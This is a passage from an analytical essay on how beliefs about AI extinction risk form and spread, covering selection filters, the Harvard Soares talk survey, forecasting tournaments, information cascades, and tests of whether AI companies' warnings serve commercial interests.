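Of the original thousand people, 33% accept all five steps, so doubters outnumber believers two to one. But 80% of those who reach the last step accept it, so anyone who consults only people who know the whole case will find four believers for every doubter.

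The sceptics' objections also look weak to believers. Two hundred people rejected step one, 160 rejected step two, and so on, but 80% of the people who considered each step accepted it. A believer could interview all 672 sceptics and conclude that every one had made an elementary mistake. Sempere has heard something similar from keen proponents of AI risk, who say that each newcomer has a "unique snowflake" reason for rejecting the theory and that they can win people over by addressing those reasons one at a time.

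Nothing in the table depends on whether the claim is true.

### When agreement among experts is still evidence

Agreement among people who know the whole case is evidence for it if a sound argument would convince more of them than a flawed one would. Suppose the last step would convince 80% of its hearers if it were sound and 50% if it were flawed. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the step is sound by 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5), and each rejection multiplies them by 0.4 (0.2 divided by 0.5). If ten people judge the step independently and eight accept it, the odds rise by a factor of about 7. If a flawed step would also have convinced 80%, the odds don't change. Even the sevenfold increase applies only to the last step, because people who rejected an earlier step are not among the ten.

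Nobody knows these percentages for AI risk, but we can look at who stops listening before the end. One of Sempere's colleagues in the forecasting group Samotsvety thought it more useful to ask whether better-informed people generally drift to one side than who wins the debates. He worried about neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy specialists who hear the first part of the case, find it implausible and go back to work. If the people who leave know as much about the disputed step as the people who stay, the agreement of those who stay is only weak evidence for the case.

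Someone's belief in AI risk is also stronger evidence if they have heard out many other strange cases without being persuaded. A commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* pointed out that effective altruists examine many candidates for the world's most important cause and can't join them all.

### Replies to the filter model

A common reply is that every widespread view has filters like these, so a careful person only needs to spend longer looking for the other side's arguments. Sempere's colleague partly agrees. He remembers online archives that answered every creationist objection to evolution, and the biologists who had those answers ready were right. Searching longer works for evolution because both sides have written down their best arguments. It works less well if nobody has developed the best objections to a view yet, because the people who might have done so lost interest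 or weren't paid to continue.

Raemon, another commenter, replied that he had held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk because clever people might be able to argue him into something false. Over about four years he read the critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and moved toward accepting the case because they didn't seem to understand or address its main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is evidence for a claim, but thought the filter limits how much one can learn from it.

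How much we can learn from the points critics miss depends on which points they are. People who leave at step two never hear steps three to five, so under the model we would expect them not to answer those steps, whether the claim is true or false. A bad answer to step two is more informative, since they considered and rejected that step. Raemon also said he had more recently seen critics address most of the real points, but they had not made him think the risk was small.

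The model does not easily explain why believers are so hard to dissuade. If they had accepted all five steps by chance alone, a good objection should work on them about as well as on anyone else, and a false view would lose a large share of its followers after one more true argument. A commenter who noticed this said that we expect the opposite from true believers, and concluded that systematic biases must have helped lead them to their belief.

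A filter can produce stubborn believers without changing anyone's mind, though, if people differ in how readily they accept this sort of argument. Suppose half of the thousand accept 95% of such steps and the other half accept 65%. The first step still convinces 80% overall. After five steps about 445 people remain, 87% of them from the more accepting half. A sixth step of the same sort would convince 91% of them, because most of the less accepting half have dropped out.

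A weak or unpleasant first step makes this worse. 1a3orn, whose exchange Noosphere89 posted under the article, compared it to email scams that begin with an absurd story so that only credulous people reply. A movement with one silly early belief, or an abrasive leader, will hear fewer objections to its other beliefs because the people likely to object have already left. 1a3orn stressed that this can happen without anyone intending it.

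The same applies to people who dismiss the danger. If a group of investors meets regularly to discuss why the fear of AI is overblown, anyone who finds the first talk glib will stop coming, and after a year almost all the members who know every rebuttal of the case for doom will be people who liked the rebuttals. A similar selection happens at AI companies. People who think nobody should build more powerful systems mostly don't apply for jobs building them, and some of those who come to think so later resign, as Coxon did. The remaining staff may worry a great deal about extinction, but they will tend to agree that their own company should carry on.

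### An evening at Harvard

Studies can avoid a selection effect by keeping unconvinced people from dropping out. No study has done this with a random sample and the whole case for AI risk, but several have done part of it.

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out the argument and raising objections to it, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought beforehand and afterwards. The main question was what probability people gave to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded.

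Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Estimates from those who had heard a great deal rose by an average of three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

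If the people who know most about AI risk are those whom the early arguments convinced, they should have arrived at the talk with higher estimates than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference, which counts against this simple filter. But everyone in the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, so most of the filtering had probably happened before they arrived.

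The survey also had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the paper. A good talk by a sceptic might have moved the newcomers 12 points the other way. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, people were being filtered out even during the event. But another 24 people answered only the second survey, so many of the 40 probably just forgot. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of willing newcomers, at least immediately afterwards.

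People who haven't chosen the topic seem to change their views much less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of the American public in which each person gave a probability of doom before and after reading one short argument. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rise was about 1.3%. In an early round that listed counterarguments below the arguments, 21 people lowered their estimate and only seven raised it.

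AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did badly at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. So the answers are very noisy, and a one-paragraph argument isn't the whole case. Still, they suggest that the Harvard result is partly due to who came.

### Sceptics who stayed to the end

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, went further with a tournament that kept sceptics listening from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and experts on various global dangers. They discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute offered money for persuading others as well as for good forecasting.

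Few people changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

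The first of those observations is only weak evidence, because someone who honestly expects a slow start and a sudden disaster would make the same forecasts. Such expectations don't as easily explain why people overestimate how worried others are, but we would expect that mistake from people who mostly talk to others who stayed for all five steps.

The tournament's experts may also have been a self-selected group. A commenter on the institute's announcement said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The discussion may not have been very good either. One participant complained of slow replies and hasty notes, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complex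 topics. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, as saying that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Some sceptics may therefore have stayed unconvinced because they never heard the case put well.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

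| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Nearly all the change in percentage points came from the concerned group. In odds, both groups barely moved, with the sceptics rising by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned falling by a factor of 1.33. The debate may not have caused even these changes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because AI risk had started to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

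These sceptics had heard and understood the case and still rejected it, which is the best evidence available against the idea that anyone who seriously engages with it will be persuaded. But the institute had picked the two groups because they disagreed strongly, and someone who has already rejected the argument once is likely to reject it again, so this isn't evidence about people in general. However, the superforecasters in the earlier tournament had not been picked for their views on AI, and they didn't change their minds much either.

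Failing to converge is also fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that nobody's had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

The sceptics still took the risks of AI seriously. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the concerned group expected this around 2045. Their median probability of severe harm from AI (extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being) over the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

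One commenter thought the concerned group had more at stake personally, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2%. That may be true of these particular people, but a superforecaster's reputation depends partly on not falling for dramatic predictions.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given it 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one event that did happen, an AI reaching gold-medal level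 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with his or her estimate of the long-run risks. The sceptics' misses on AI therefore do not show that they were also wrong about the danger. The misses are a good reason to distrust a forecast of low risk if it depends on slow progress, but little reason to distrust it if it depends on people noticing the danger and dealing with it.

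### How a group can agree on very little evidence

People don't only judge the arguments for themselves. They also watch what others conclude, and the adversarial collaboration found a sign of this. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the years to 2030 was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would mean surprising new information had come out, although deference could also explain it.

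Following well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it can mislead people when those colleagues are following each other. In an information cascade, people copy earlier opinions one after another, so many agree based on little evidence.

Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether a new AI system is dangerous. They start with no leaning either way, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them, and tosses a coin if the two answers look equally likely.

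The first researcher announces what her own evidence suggests. If the second researcher's evidence agrees, he announces the same thing. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chance that both are right is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 59.5%. The chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 19.5%. They disagree the remaining 21% of the time.

If the first two agree, the third should join them whatever her own evidence suggests, because their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 3.05 (59.5 divided by 19.5), while her own evidence has a ratio of only 2.33 (0.7 divided by 0.3). Her announcement therefore gives the fourth researcher no new information, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Eventually a pair agrees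 and starts a cascade, which has a 19.5 in 79 chance, or about 25%, of being wrong.

A hundred researchers could then all agree, and their agreement would still give a likelihood ratio of only about 3. If each had instead announced what their own evidence suggested, the majority would be wrong less than one time in ten thousand.

Nobody in this example is biased, lazy or afraid. In the real debate, unlike in the example, researchers publish their reasons, so a careful reader can check more than a list of names. But few people check most of the reasons, and a politician or journalist who hears that the experts agree is in much the same position as the fourth researcher.

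In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of social influence on 144 students in Zurich. They asked the students factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, had them answer each question five times, and paid them for accuracy. Between rounds, some students saw none of the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. In the groups that saw other people's answers, the estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become reliably more accurate.

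Copying didn't necessarily hurt the students. The average squared error of a set of guesses equals the squared error of their mean plus the spread of the guesses around it, so if copying narrows the spread without moving the mean, the average squared error falls. Copying harms outsiders who mistake the group's agreement for accuracy. A group of AI researchers whose estimates all lie between 15% and 25% may have reached that range independently, or they may have started with estimates as far apart as 1% and 60% and converged over years of talking to each other.

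In the Harvard survey, the audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates changed tended to become surer of them. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. That may be right, but the students in Zurich became surer without the group learning anything.

### Pressure to agree

People sometimes go along with a group because disagreeing is unpleasant or puts them at a disadvantage. Sempere describes such pressure among people in the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere who worry about AI. In his circle, he felt he was supposed to accept Soares' objection to Carlsmith's low estimate outright, though he would rather have given some weight to both the objection and Carlsmith's method. He also noticed that people who moved to the Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI, and he suspected that the movement's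 leaders there treated belief in short timelines and high risk as a sign of rationality.

People who move to the Bay Area also meet people who build these systems, and they were probably more worried than most before they moved. Like the high expectations of Anthropic's staff, the pattern Sempere saw has several possible explanations. It could come from what people learn there, from who chooses to move, or from pressure. Sempere argues for pressure, saying that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them easier to persuade of almost anything, true or false.

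Sempere had seen this at a rationality camp for young people that he took part in. The camp had links to the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. He quotes one of the center's co-founders, who had since left, as saying that the workshops had a background aim, usually hidden, of making people afraid of AI risk and perhaps recruiting them. This is a serious charge, but it comes from one former insider and concerns intentions, which others who were there may remember differently. Sempere says that he is largely reacting to the years from 2016 to 2019, that the camp has since separated from the center and tried to improve, and that his experience may not generalise.

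Inside an AI company, people can face this pressure while depending on the company for their salary. An employee who tells colleagues that the danger is exaggerated may annoy the safety team, and one who says that the company should stop training models is telling everyone there that their work is wrong. Shares and confidentiality agreements give both employees reasons to keep quiet in public. The pressure evidently doesn't silence everyone, since Hubinger backed Coxon's warning and kept working at Anthropic. But we can't count how many of the employees who said nothing agreed with Coxon, or how many thought the warning was silly.

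Political parties can produce agreement faster because many people take their cue from a few, as Little and Nunnari's experiment with party endorsements suggested. Once Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, a Republican official who privately worried about it had to choose between saying so and staying on good terms with the president. If a thousand officials then repeat his view, they add little evidence to what he had when he formed it, and Democrats who become alarmed because he rejects the fear add just as little.

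### Saying what you think before you defer

A partial remedy is for people to state two numbers. The first, which effective altruists often call an independent impression, is based on their own reading of the evidence. The second, an all-things-considered view, also takes into account what other people think.

Suppose a researcher estimates from the evidence that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and four colleagues she respects each say 30%. She gives all five opinions equal weight and arrives at 25%. If she announces only the 25%, a newcomer will hear five people who roughly agree and may count them as five separate assessments. If she announces both numbers, she can still act on the 25%, but the newcomer learns that one of the five looked at the evidence and found it unconvincing, and can ask her why.

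The same habit would stop the cascade in the earlier example. If one researcher added that her own evidence pointed the other way, the likelihood ratio behind the consensus would fall from 3.05 to about 1.3, and the next researcher's evidence would count again.

Sempere similarly recommends separating the probability that a model or argument produces from one's final probability, which allows for the chance that the model or argument is wrong. He has the impression that some of the most alarmed people skip this allowance. A sceptic can skip it too, by multiplying the probabilities of six doubtful steps and quoting the tiny result as a final view.

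Separating the two numbers does little to correct for the filter, because a person's own view depends on which arguments she has heard. Sempere faced this problem when he wondered what people in the AI industry think of the risk. He wanted the impression they had formed from working with the most advanced models, but many of them had already heard the safety community's arguments, and he wasn't sure how anyone could separate that impression from the arguments' influence.

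## What would show that a story about AI serves an interest

Filters and social pressure can sustain a belief in a community whether or not it is true. Many critics of AI companies think money sustains talk of extinction in the same way. The hype claim is that warnings of danger advertise how powerful the product is, and the distraction claim is that they draw attention away from harms AI does now. Other critics make the regulatory capture claim or, conversely, argue that the reassurance narrative exists to keep regulators away. All of these are functional claims, and people usually support them only by showing that somebody gains from the story.

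### Intent, benefit and persistence

A functional claim can be about intent, meaning that people tell the story to benefit from it. It can be about benefit, meaning that the story brings somebody money, attention or favorable rules. Or it can be about persistence, meaning that people keep telling the story because of the benefit and would tell it less if the benefit stopped.

Critics often mix claims about who benefits from a story about AI with claims about why people tell it. The headline of technology critic Paris Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) ends "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", which is about intent. The line underneath is only about benefit, that such stories generate press and impress potential investors. Michael Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) is also about benefit, describing extinction warnings that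 "can double as a sales pitch". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour writes that what insiders really mean by their warnings is that their work demands unprecedented investment. He adds that the fantasy distracts from real damage, which could be true whatever the insiders mean.

Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". This claim about the story's origin is doubtful, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was making the argument before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Origin also matters less than it seems to, because something can outlast the reason first given for it. Karl Marx said the plague was the pretext for an English labour law of 1349, but laws of that kind lasted for centuries after the pretext had gone.

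A functional claim involves intent, benefit and persistence, and each needs its own evidence. An email in which a chief executive plans to impress investors with a warning would show intent, even if the warning frightened them off. If the share price jumped after the warning, that would show benefit, even if the executive had expected it to fall. Neither would show that the warning persists because of its benefit, since the executive might have given it for ten years already and might keep giving it if the price collapsed.

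A belief can help a group survive without that benefit explaining why the group holds it. In an essay in *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines ten communities that are about to fall apart because they have no religion. A prophet visits all ten. One community accepts his teaching because its members like his looks, and the other nine perish. The survivors' need for a religion doesn't explain why they have one. Similarly, an AI company's warnings could save it by attracting investors, even though its founders give them only because a book convinced them. The benefit would not explain why these founders give warnings, but it could help explain why so many of the surviving companies have founders who do.

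### The loop from the benefit back to the story

Cohen was arguing with the political scientist Jon Elster about Marxist explanations, such as the claim that capitalist societies have certain laws because those laws serve capitalists. Elster thought that most of these explanations only identified a benefit. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (Elster, 1979) set five conditions for a valid functional explanation. In the table, the story is that AI could kill everyone, and the benefit is investment.

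| Elster's condition | AI example |
|---|---|
| The story causes the benefit | Founders' warnings lead investors to put in more money than they otherwise would |
| The benefit is good for some group | The money helps AI companies |
| The people telling the story don't intend the benefit | The founders warn people because they are afraid |
| The group doesn't recognise the benefit, or doesn't recognise that the story causes it | The companies think that investors came only for the technology |
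| The benefit keeps the story going, through a feedback loop that passes through the group | Companies whose founders give warnings grow faster, hire more people who share the fear and reach a larger audience |

The feedback loop is the most important condition and the one critics most often skip. Without it, warnings and investment could still rise together because something else causes both. Elster gives an example from the ancient world, where the poor in very unequal societies tended to accept their position. Their acceptance was useful to the rulers, but severe inequality explained both the acceptance and its usefulness. Similarly, rapid technical progress in AI could both frighten researchers and attract investors, even if no investor ever listened to a warning.

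The conditions about intending and recognising the benefit are meant to separate functional explanations from ordinary plans. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, argues that neither is necessary. His example is a theory about why the American bureaucracy grows. Members of Congress win votes by helping constituents who have trouble with government agencies, so larger agencies mean more people to help and more safe seats. Members busy with this work have less time to supervise the agencies, which gives the agencies more freedom. The loop works whether or not the members have noticed it. After so many articles on the subject, every AI company must know that its warnings might be good marketing, but if a similar loop exists, it will keep working after the executives have read about it. If companies would issue fewer warnings once warnings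 stopped bringing in money, the benefit explains at least some of the warnings.

### Cohen's reply

Cohen thought we can know that a benefit explains something before we know how. A child can know that a match lit because somebody struck it, without knowing about friction or oxygen. Similarly, if factories grow when growth would cut their costs, and not otherwise, it is reasonable to conclude that they grow because of the savings. We can find out later whether managers planned the growth or competition wiped out the small factories.

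Explaining a story about AI by the interest it serves depends on what Cohen calls a consequence law, a regular pattern in which a thing appears when it would tend to bring a benefit. Applied to AI, the law would be that companies warn of extinction whenever warnings would raise money, and not otherwise. A critic who showed this across many companies and years would have good evidence that the warnings persist because they raise money, even without leaked memos.

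Elster conceded that this argument is "hard to fault" in principle, but he had practical objections. Historians often have too few cases to establish a law (capitalism arose only once), and he thought they would do better to look for the mechanism than for more cases. Even a genuine law might not explain a particular case, because another cause could have produced the effect first. For example, a founder might belong to an industry that warns people for profit, but have been warning them out of fear for years.

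Elster's advice to look for the mechanism seems right here, because there are only a few leading AI developers and they have been through only one boom. But each developer makes hundreds of statements to investors, customers, legislators and the press. These statements vary much more than the companies do, so a critic could still make some use of Cohen's method by comparing the statements.

Cohen also described several ways a benefit could sustain what produces it, and each has a plausible AI version. A press office could notice that warnings come before good funding rounds and plan more warnings. Founders could find that audiences respond to the frightening parts of a talk and gradually dwell on those parts without planning to, much as an organ adapts through use in Lamarck's theory of evolution. They could deceive themselves, half noticing that fear is good for business and avoiding the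 thought. Or, as in Darwin's theory, founders could stay the same while those whose message happens to be profitable outcompete the rest.

### When nobody is insincere

The Darwinian version doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. It works like the industrial selection in heart medicine, with investors in place of drug companies. Suppose investors prefer founders who expect AI to be enormously powerful, and people who expect this are also more likely to fear it. The investors then fund those founders, the founders tell the public about their fears, and sincere warnings become common in the industry.

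Even if founders who warn about AI are more likely to get funding, the warnings may not be the reason. Suppose 40 of 100 would-be founders expect AI to be enormously powerful, and 20 of those 40 also expect great danger. The other 60 expect neither. Investors who care only about ambition fund half of the 40 and one in ten of the 60, which makes 26 companies. Ten of the 26 have worried founders, so the worried share rises from 20% of would-be founders to 38% of funded ones, even though the investors didn't consider worry.

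Now suppose investors take worry as a sign of a powerful product, so they fund 15 of the 20 worried founders but only five of the 20 equally ambitious founders who are not worried. The worried share rises from 38% to 58%. Only that increase supports the hype claim, and a critic can measure it only by comparing equally ambitious founders.

One of Anthropic's early investors discusses a real counterfactual of this kind in *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. Someone had suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without money from this investor and Moskovitz. The investor replied that the founders would have raised an equivalent amount anyway, perhaps at a better valuation, although pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped them recruit. If that is right, these investors' concerns did not decide whether the company got its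 money. But investors who fear AI have a motive to believe that the company would have been funded without them, because otherwise their own money may have sped up what they fear.

### A claim that no statement could refute

A loose claim that a story about AI serves an interest is hard to refute because opposite statements can both be made to fit it. A critic can call a company's warning of extinction an advertisement, or its promise of a safe product an attempt to keep regulators away. The critic can also say that a company asks for rules to shut out competitors or opposes them to save money. Someone who would have called either of two opposite statements self-serving learns nothing about the company's motives from hearing one of them, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

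Cohen, who defended functional explanations, complained about fellow Marxists who offered such explanations but rarely said what evidence would count against them. They said that the state serves capitalism and counted laws that helped business as proof, but they also explained welfare payments and union rights as indirect help for business.

Changing the timescale is another way to rescue a functional claim. When the state acts against capitalists' short-term interests, its critics can say that it is protecting capitalists' long-term interests. Elster summed up this move as "heads I win, tails you lose". Similarly, OpenAI stated that it had paused training of its most advanced models, and a critic can call the pause an investment in public trust. Elster answers that only someone with a plan can accept a loss now for a later gain. Investors who dislike a pause may take their money elsewhere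 long before the company benefits from any added trust, so such a filter would tend to remove companies that pause. A critic who appeals to the long run is therefore claiming intent, and needs evidence of a plan.

Warnings and reassurances can both be self-serving if they come from different companies or go to different audiences. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) describes several interests at work. The heads of OpenAI and Meta were backing rules that start-ups would struggle to afford, some investors in newer companies were fighting regulation, and large American companies were asking Europe to exempt their general-purpose AI from its strictest rules. Self-interest could explain all of this, but "it benefits the industry" is too vague to predict any of it. A critic can make the explanation testable by stating in advance who should say what, when and to whom.

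| Claim | Who should speak | What they should say | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Companies selling the most capable models | Our product is so capable that it is dangerous | Before share sales and launches | Investors and business customers |
| Distraction | Companies facing complaints about present harms | Extinction matters more | After a lawsuit or scandal | Journalists and legislators |
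| Regulatory capture | Companies that can afford the rules better than their rivals can | We need these particular rules | While legislators are drafting a law | Legislators and regulators |
| Reassurance for profit | Companies that the rules would cost most | Critics exaggerate the danger, or China will win | While legislators are drafting a law | Legislators and voters |

The claim that AI companies warn about risk to hype their products would be less plausible if the companies gave just as many warnings when they had nothing to sell, or left the warnings out of their sales meetings.

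### Six tests

The table lists six ways to check whether someone's stake is driving what they say about AI risk. The checks apply to reassurances as well as warnings.

| Test | What to expect from sincere belief | What to expect from self-interest | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare companies with different stakes | Companies with similar evidence say similar things, whatever they sell | What companies say follows what they stand to gain | Persistence |
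| Find statements from before the stake existed | The speaker already held the view | The view appears or changes when the stake does | Intent |
| Look for costly statements | The speaker keeps making them at a loss | The speaker softens or drops them when they cost too much | Intent |
| Read private records | The speaker says the same in private and acts on it | The speaker has private doubts, or discusses how useful the message is | Intent |
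| Measure the effect on the audience | The message may help or hurt the speaker | The message brings the speaker money, attention or helpful rules | Benefit |
| Compare other dangerous industries | Companies warn people when they believe the danger is serious | Companies warn people when warnings pay | Persistence |

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) uses several of these tests and concludes that the hype, distraction and regulatory capture claims are all "clearly false". His evidence is strongest against the claim that executives invented the danger. It doesn't show whether the warnings benefit their companies, or whether any such benefit helps keep the warnings going.

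Comparing companies is difficult because people's stakes can shape their beliefs, but their beliefs can also influence which stakes they take on. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Running it may have made him less worried, or he may have been willing to run it because he already wasn't worried. Tracking whether people's views shift when they change jobs would help to show which explanation is right. Alexander instead compares company staff with academics and former employees, whom he finds just as concerned. This shows that people can be concerned about AI without drawing a company salary, but it doesn't explain why companies repeat that concern in public.

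A statement that harms the speaker's own interests is good evidence about the speaker's motives. Alexander's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is hard to explain as salesmanship for OpenAI, but it reveals little about the executives who stayed. A company's warning would be similar evidence if it lost the company a customer or delayed a launch. The company must have expected that harm when it gave the warning, since a warning can also hurt a company by accident.

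Private records could expose a lie but not motivated reasoning, and records from a single company can support different conclusions. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a presentation by Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. So at least some people at OpenAI were discussing the danger seriously in private, while one of its leaders apparently saw no commercial use for the plan. That is slight evidence against the idea that safety was a marketing scheme from the start, although it rests on one participant's memory and concerns a plan to cooperate, not a public warning.

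A researcher could test whether a warning about AI attracts investment by randomly showing investors one of three pitches for the same AI company. The first would describe a modest product, the second a very powerful one, and the third the same powerful product with a warning that it could escape control. If the third pitch attracts no more money than the second, the warning doesn't work as an advertisement to those investors. Executives might still have intended it as one, because people also try marketing that fails. If the warning does attract more money, sincere founders would get that money too, so the result wouldn't show whether a founder is sincere or cynical.

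Cohen's method needs additional cases, which other industries can provide. If frightening people sells powerful products, makers of reactors, aircraft and chemicals should also emphasize the dangers of theirs. A critic can reply that AI is different, and it may be. Arms manufacturers advertise how destructive their products are because their customers want destructive weapons, whereas the risk of a crash doesn't attract airline passengers. But the critic should say before looking at the record whether AI is more like a missile or an airliner, and why.

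### One test in numbers

Alexander's evidence about Amodei includes a 62-page discussion of AI safety strategy from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. It also includes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried about an arms race and hoped AI developers could cooperate. How much such evidence should change someone's mind depends on which explanations they are comparing.

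Suppose that someone searches an executive's old writings for a warning about AI from before they had a company. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before the search | Chance of finding an early warning | Probability after finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, and would be just as prominent without the belief | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| Sincere, but prominent because investors favour people with the belief | 30% | 60% | 40% |
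| Gives warnings only because of the stake | 30% | 10% | 7% |

A sincere executive is six times as likely to have left an early warning as one who gives warnings only because of the stake, so finding one lowers the probability of the cynical explanation from 30% to 7%. It doesn't help distinguish between the two kinds of sincere executive, who are equally likely to have left an early warning. The probability that investors' preferences explain the executive's prominence therefore rises from 30% to 40%.

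The likelihood ratio of 6 also holds only if the searcher picked the executive before looking. Suppose someone searches the writings of ten executives and reports only that at least one of them gave an early warning. The chance of finding such a warning is about 65% even if all ten give warnings only because of the stake. If all ten are sincere, it is almost 100%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.5.

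## Do warnings of danger help sell AI?

Critics were already calling AI companies' warnings of danger hype before ChatGPT came out. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but released only a small version of it. OpenAI said that people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, since calling a model "too dangerous to release" attracted more press than test scores and outsiders could not check the claim. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

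In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport named this style of publicity "doom trolling". He compares Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* to Ford publishing a slick report, with animated graphics, warning that its most popular pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their products could wreck the economy or kill everyone, they should stop at once and try to stop everybody else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

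The comparison with Ford leaves out what makes the hype claim plausible. A fire risk makes a truck less appealing to buyers, but an AI system that could outwit its makers would presumably also be very good at office work. A warning about such a system therefore also advertises its abilities, and journalists spread that advertisement for free. This can happen even if the executives aren't lying about the danger.

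Newport's dilemma is about whether the companies are behaving decently, and he offers no evidence that the warnings bring in money. He also gives little attention to an executive who believes in the danger but thinks rivals would build the same thing anyway. Newport could fairly reply that such a person should try much harder to stop the rivals. But people often fail to act on what they believe, and someone with a fortune in shares has a strong motive to accept the argument for carrying on.

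### Claude Mythos Preview

Of the cases critics cite, the one most like GPT-2 came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

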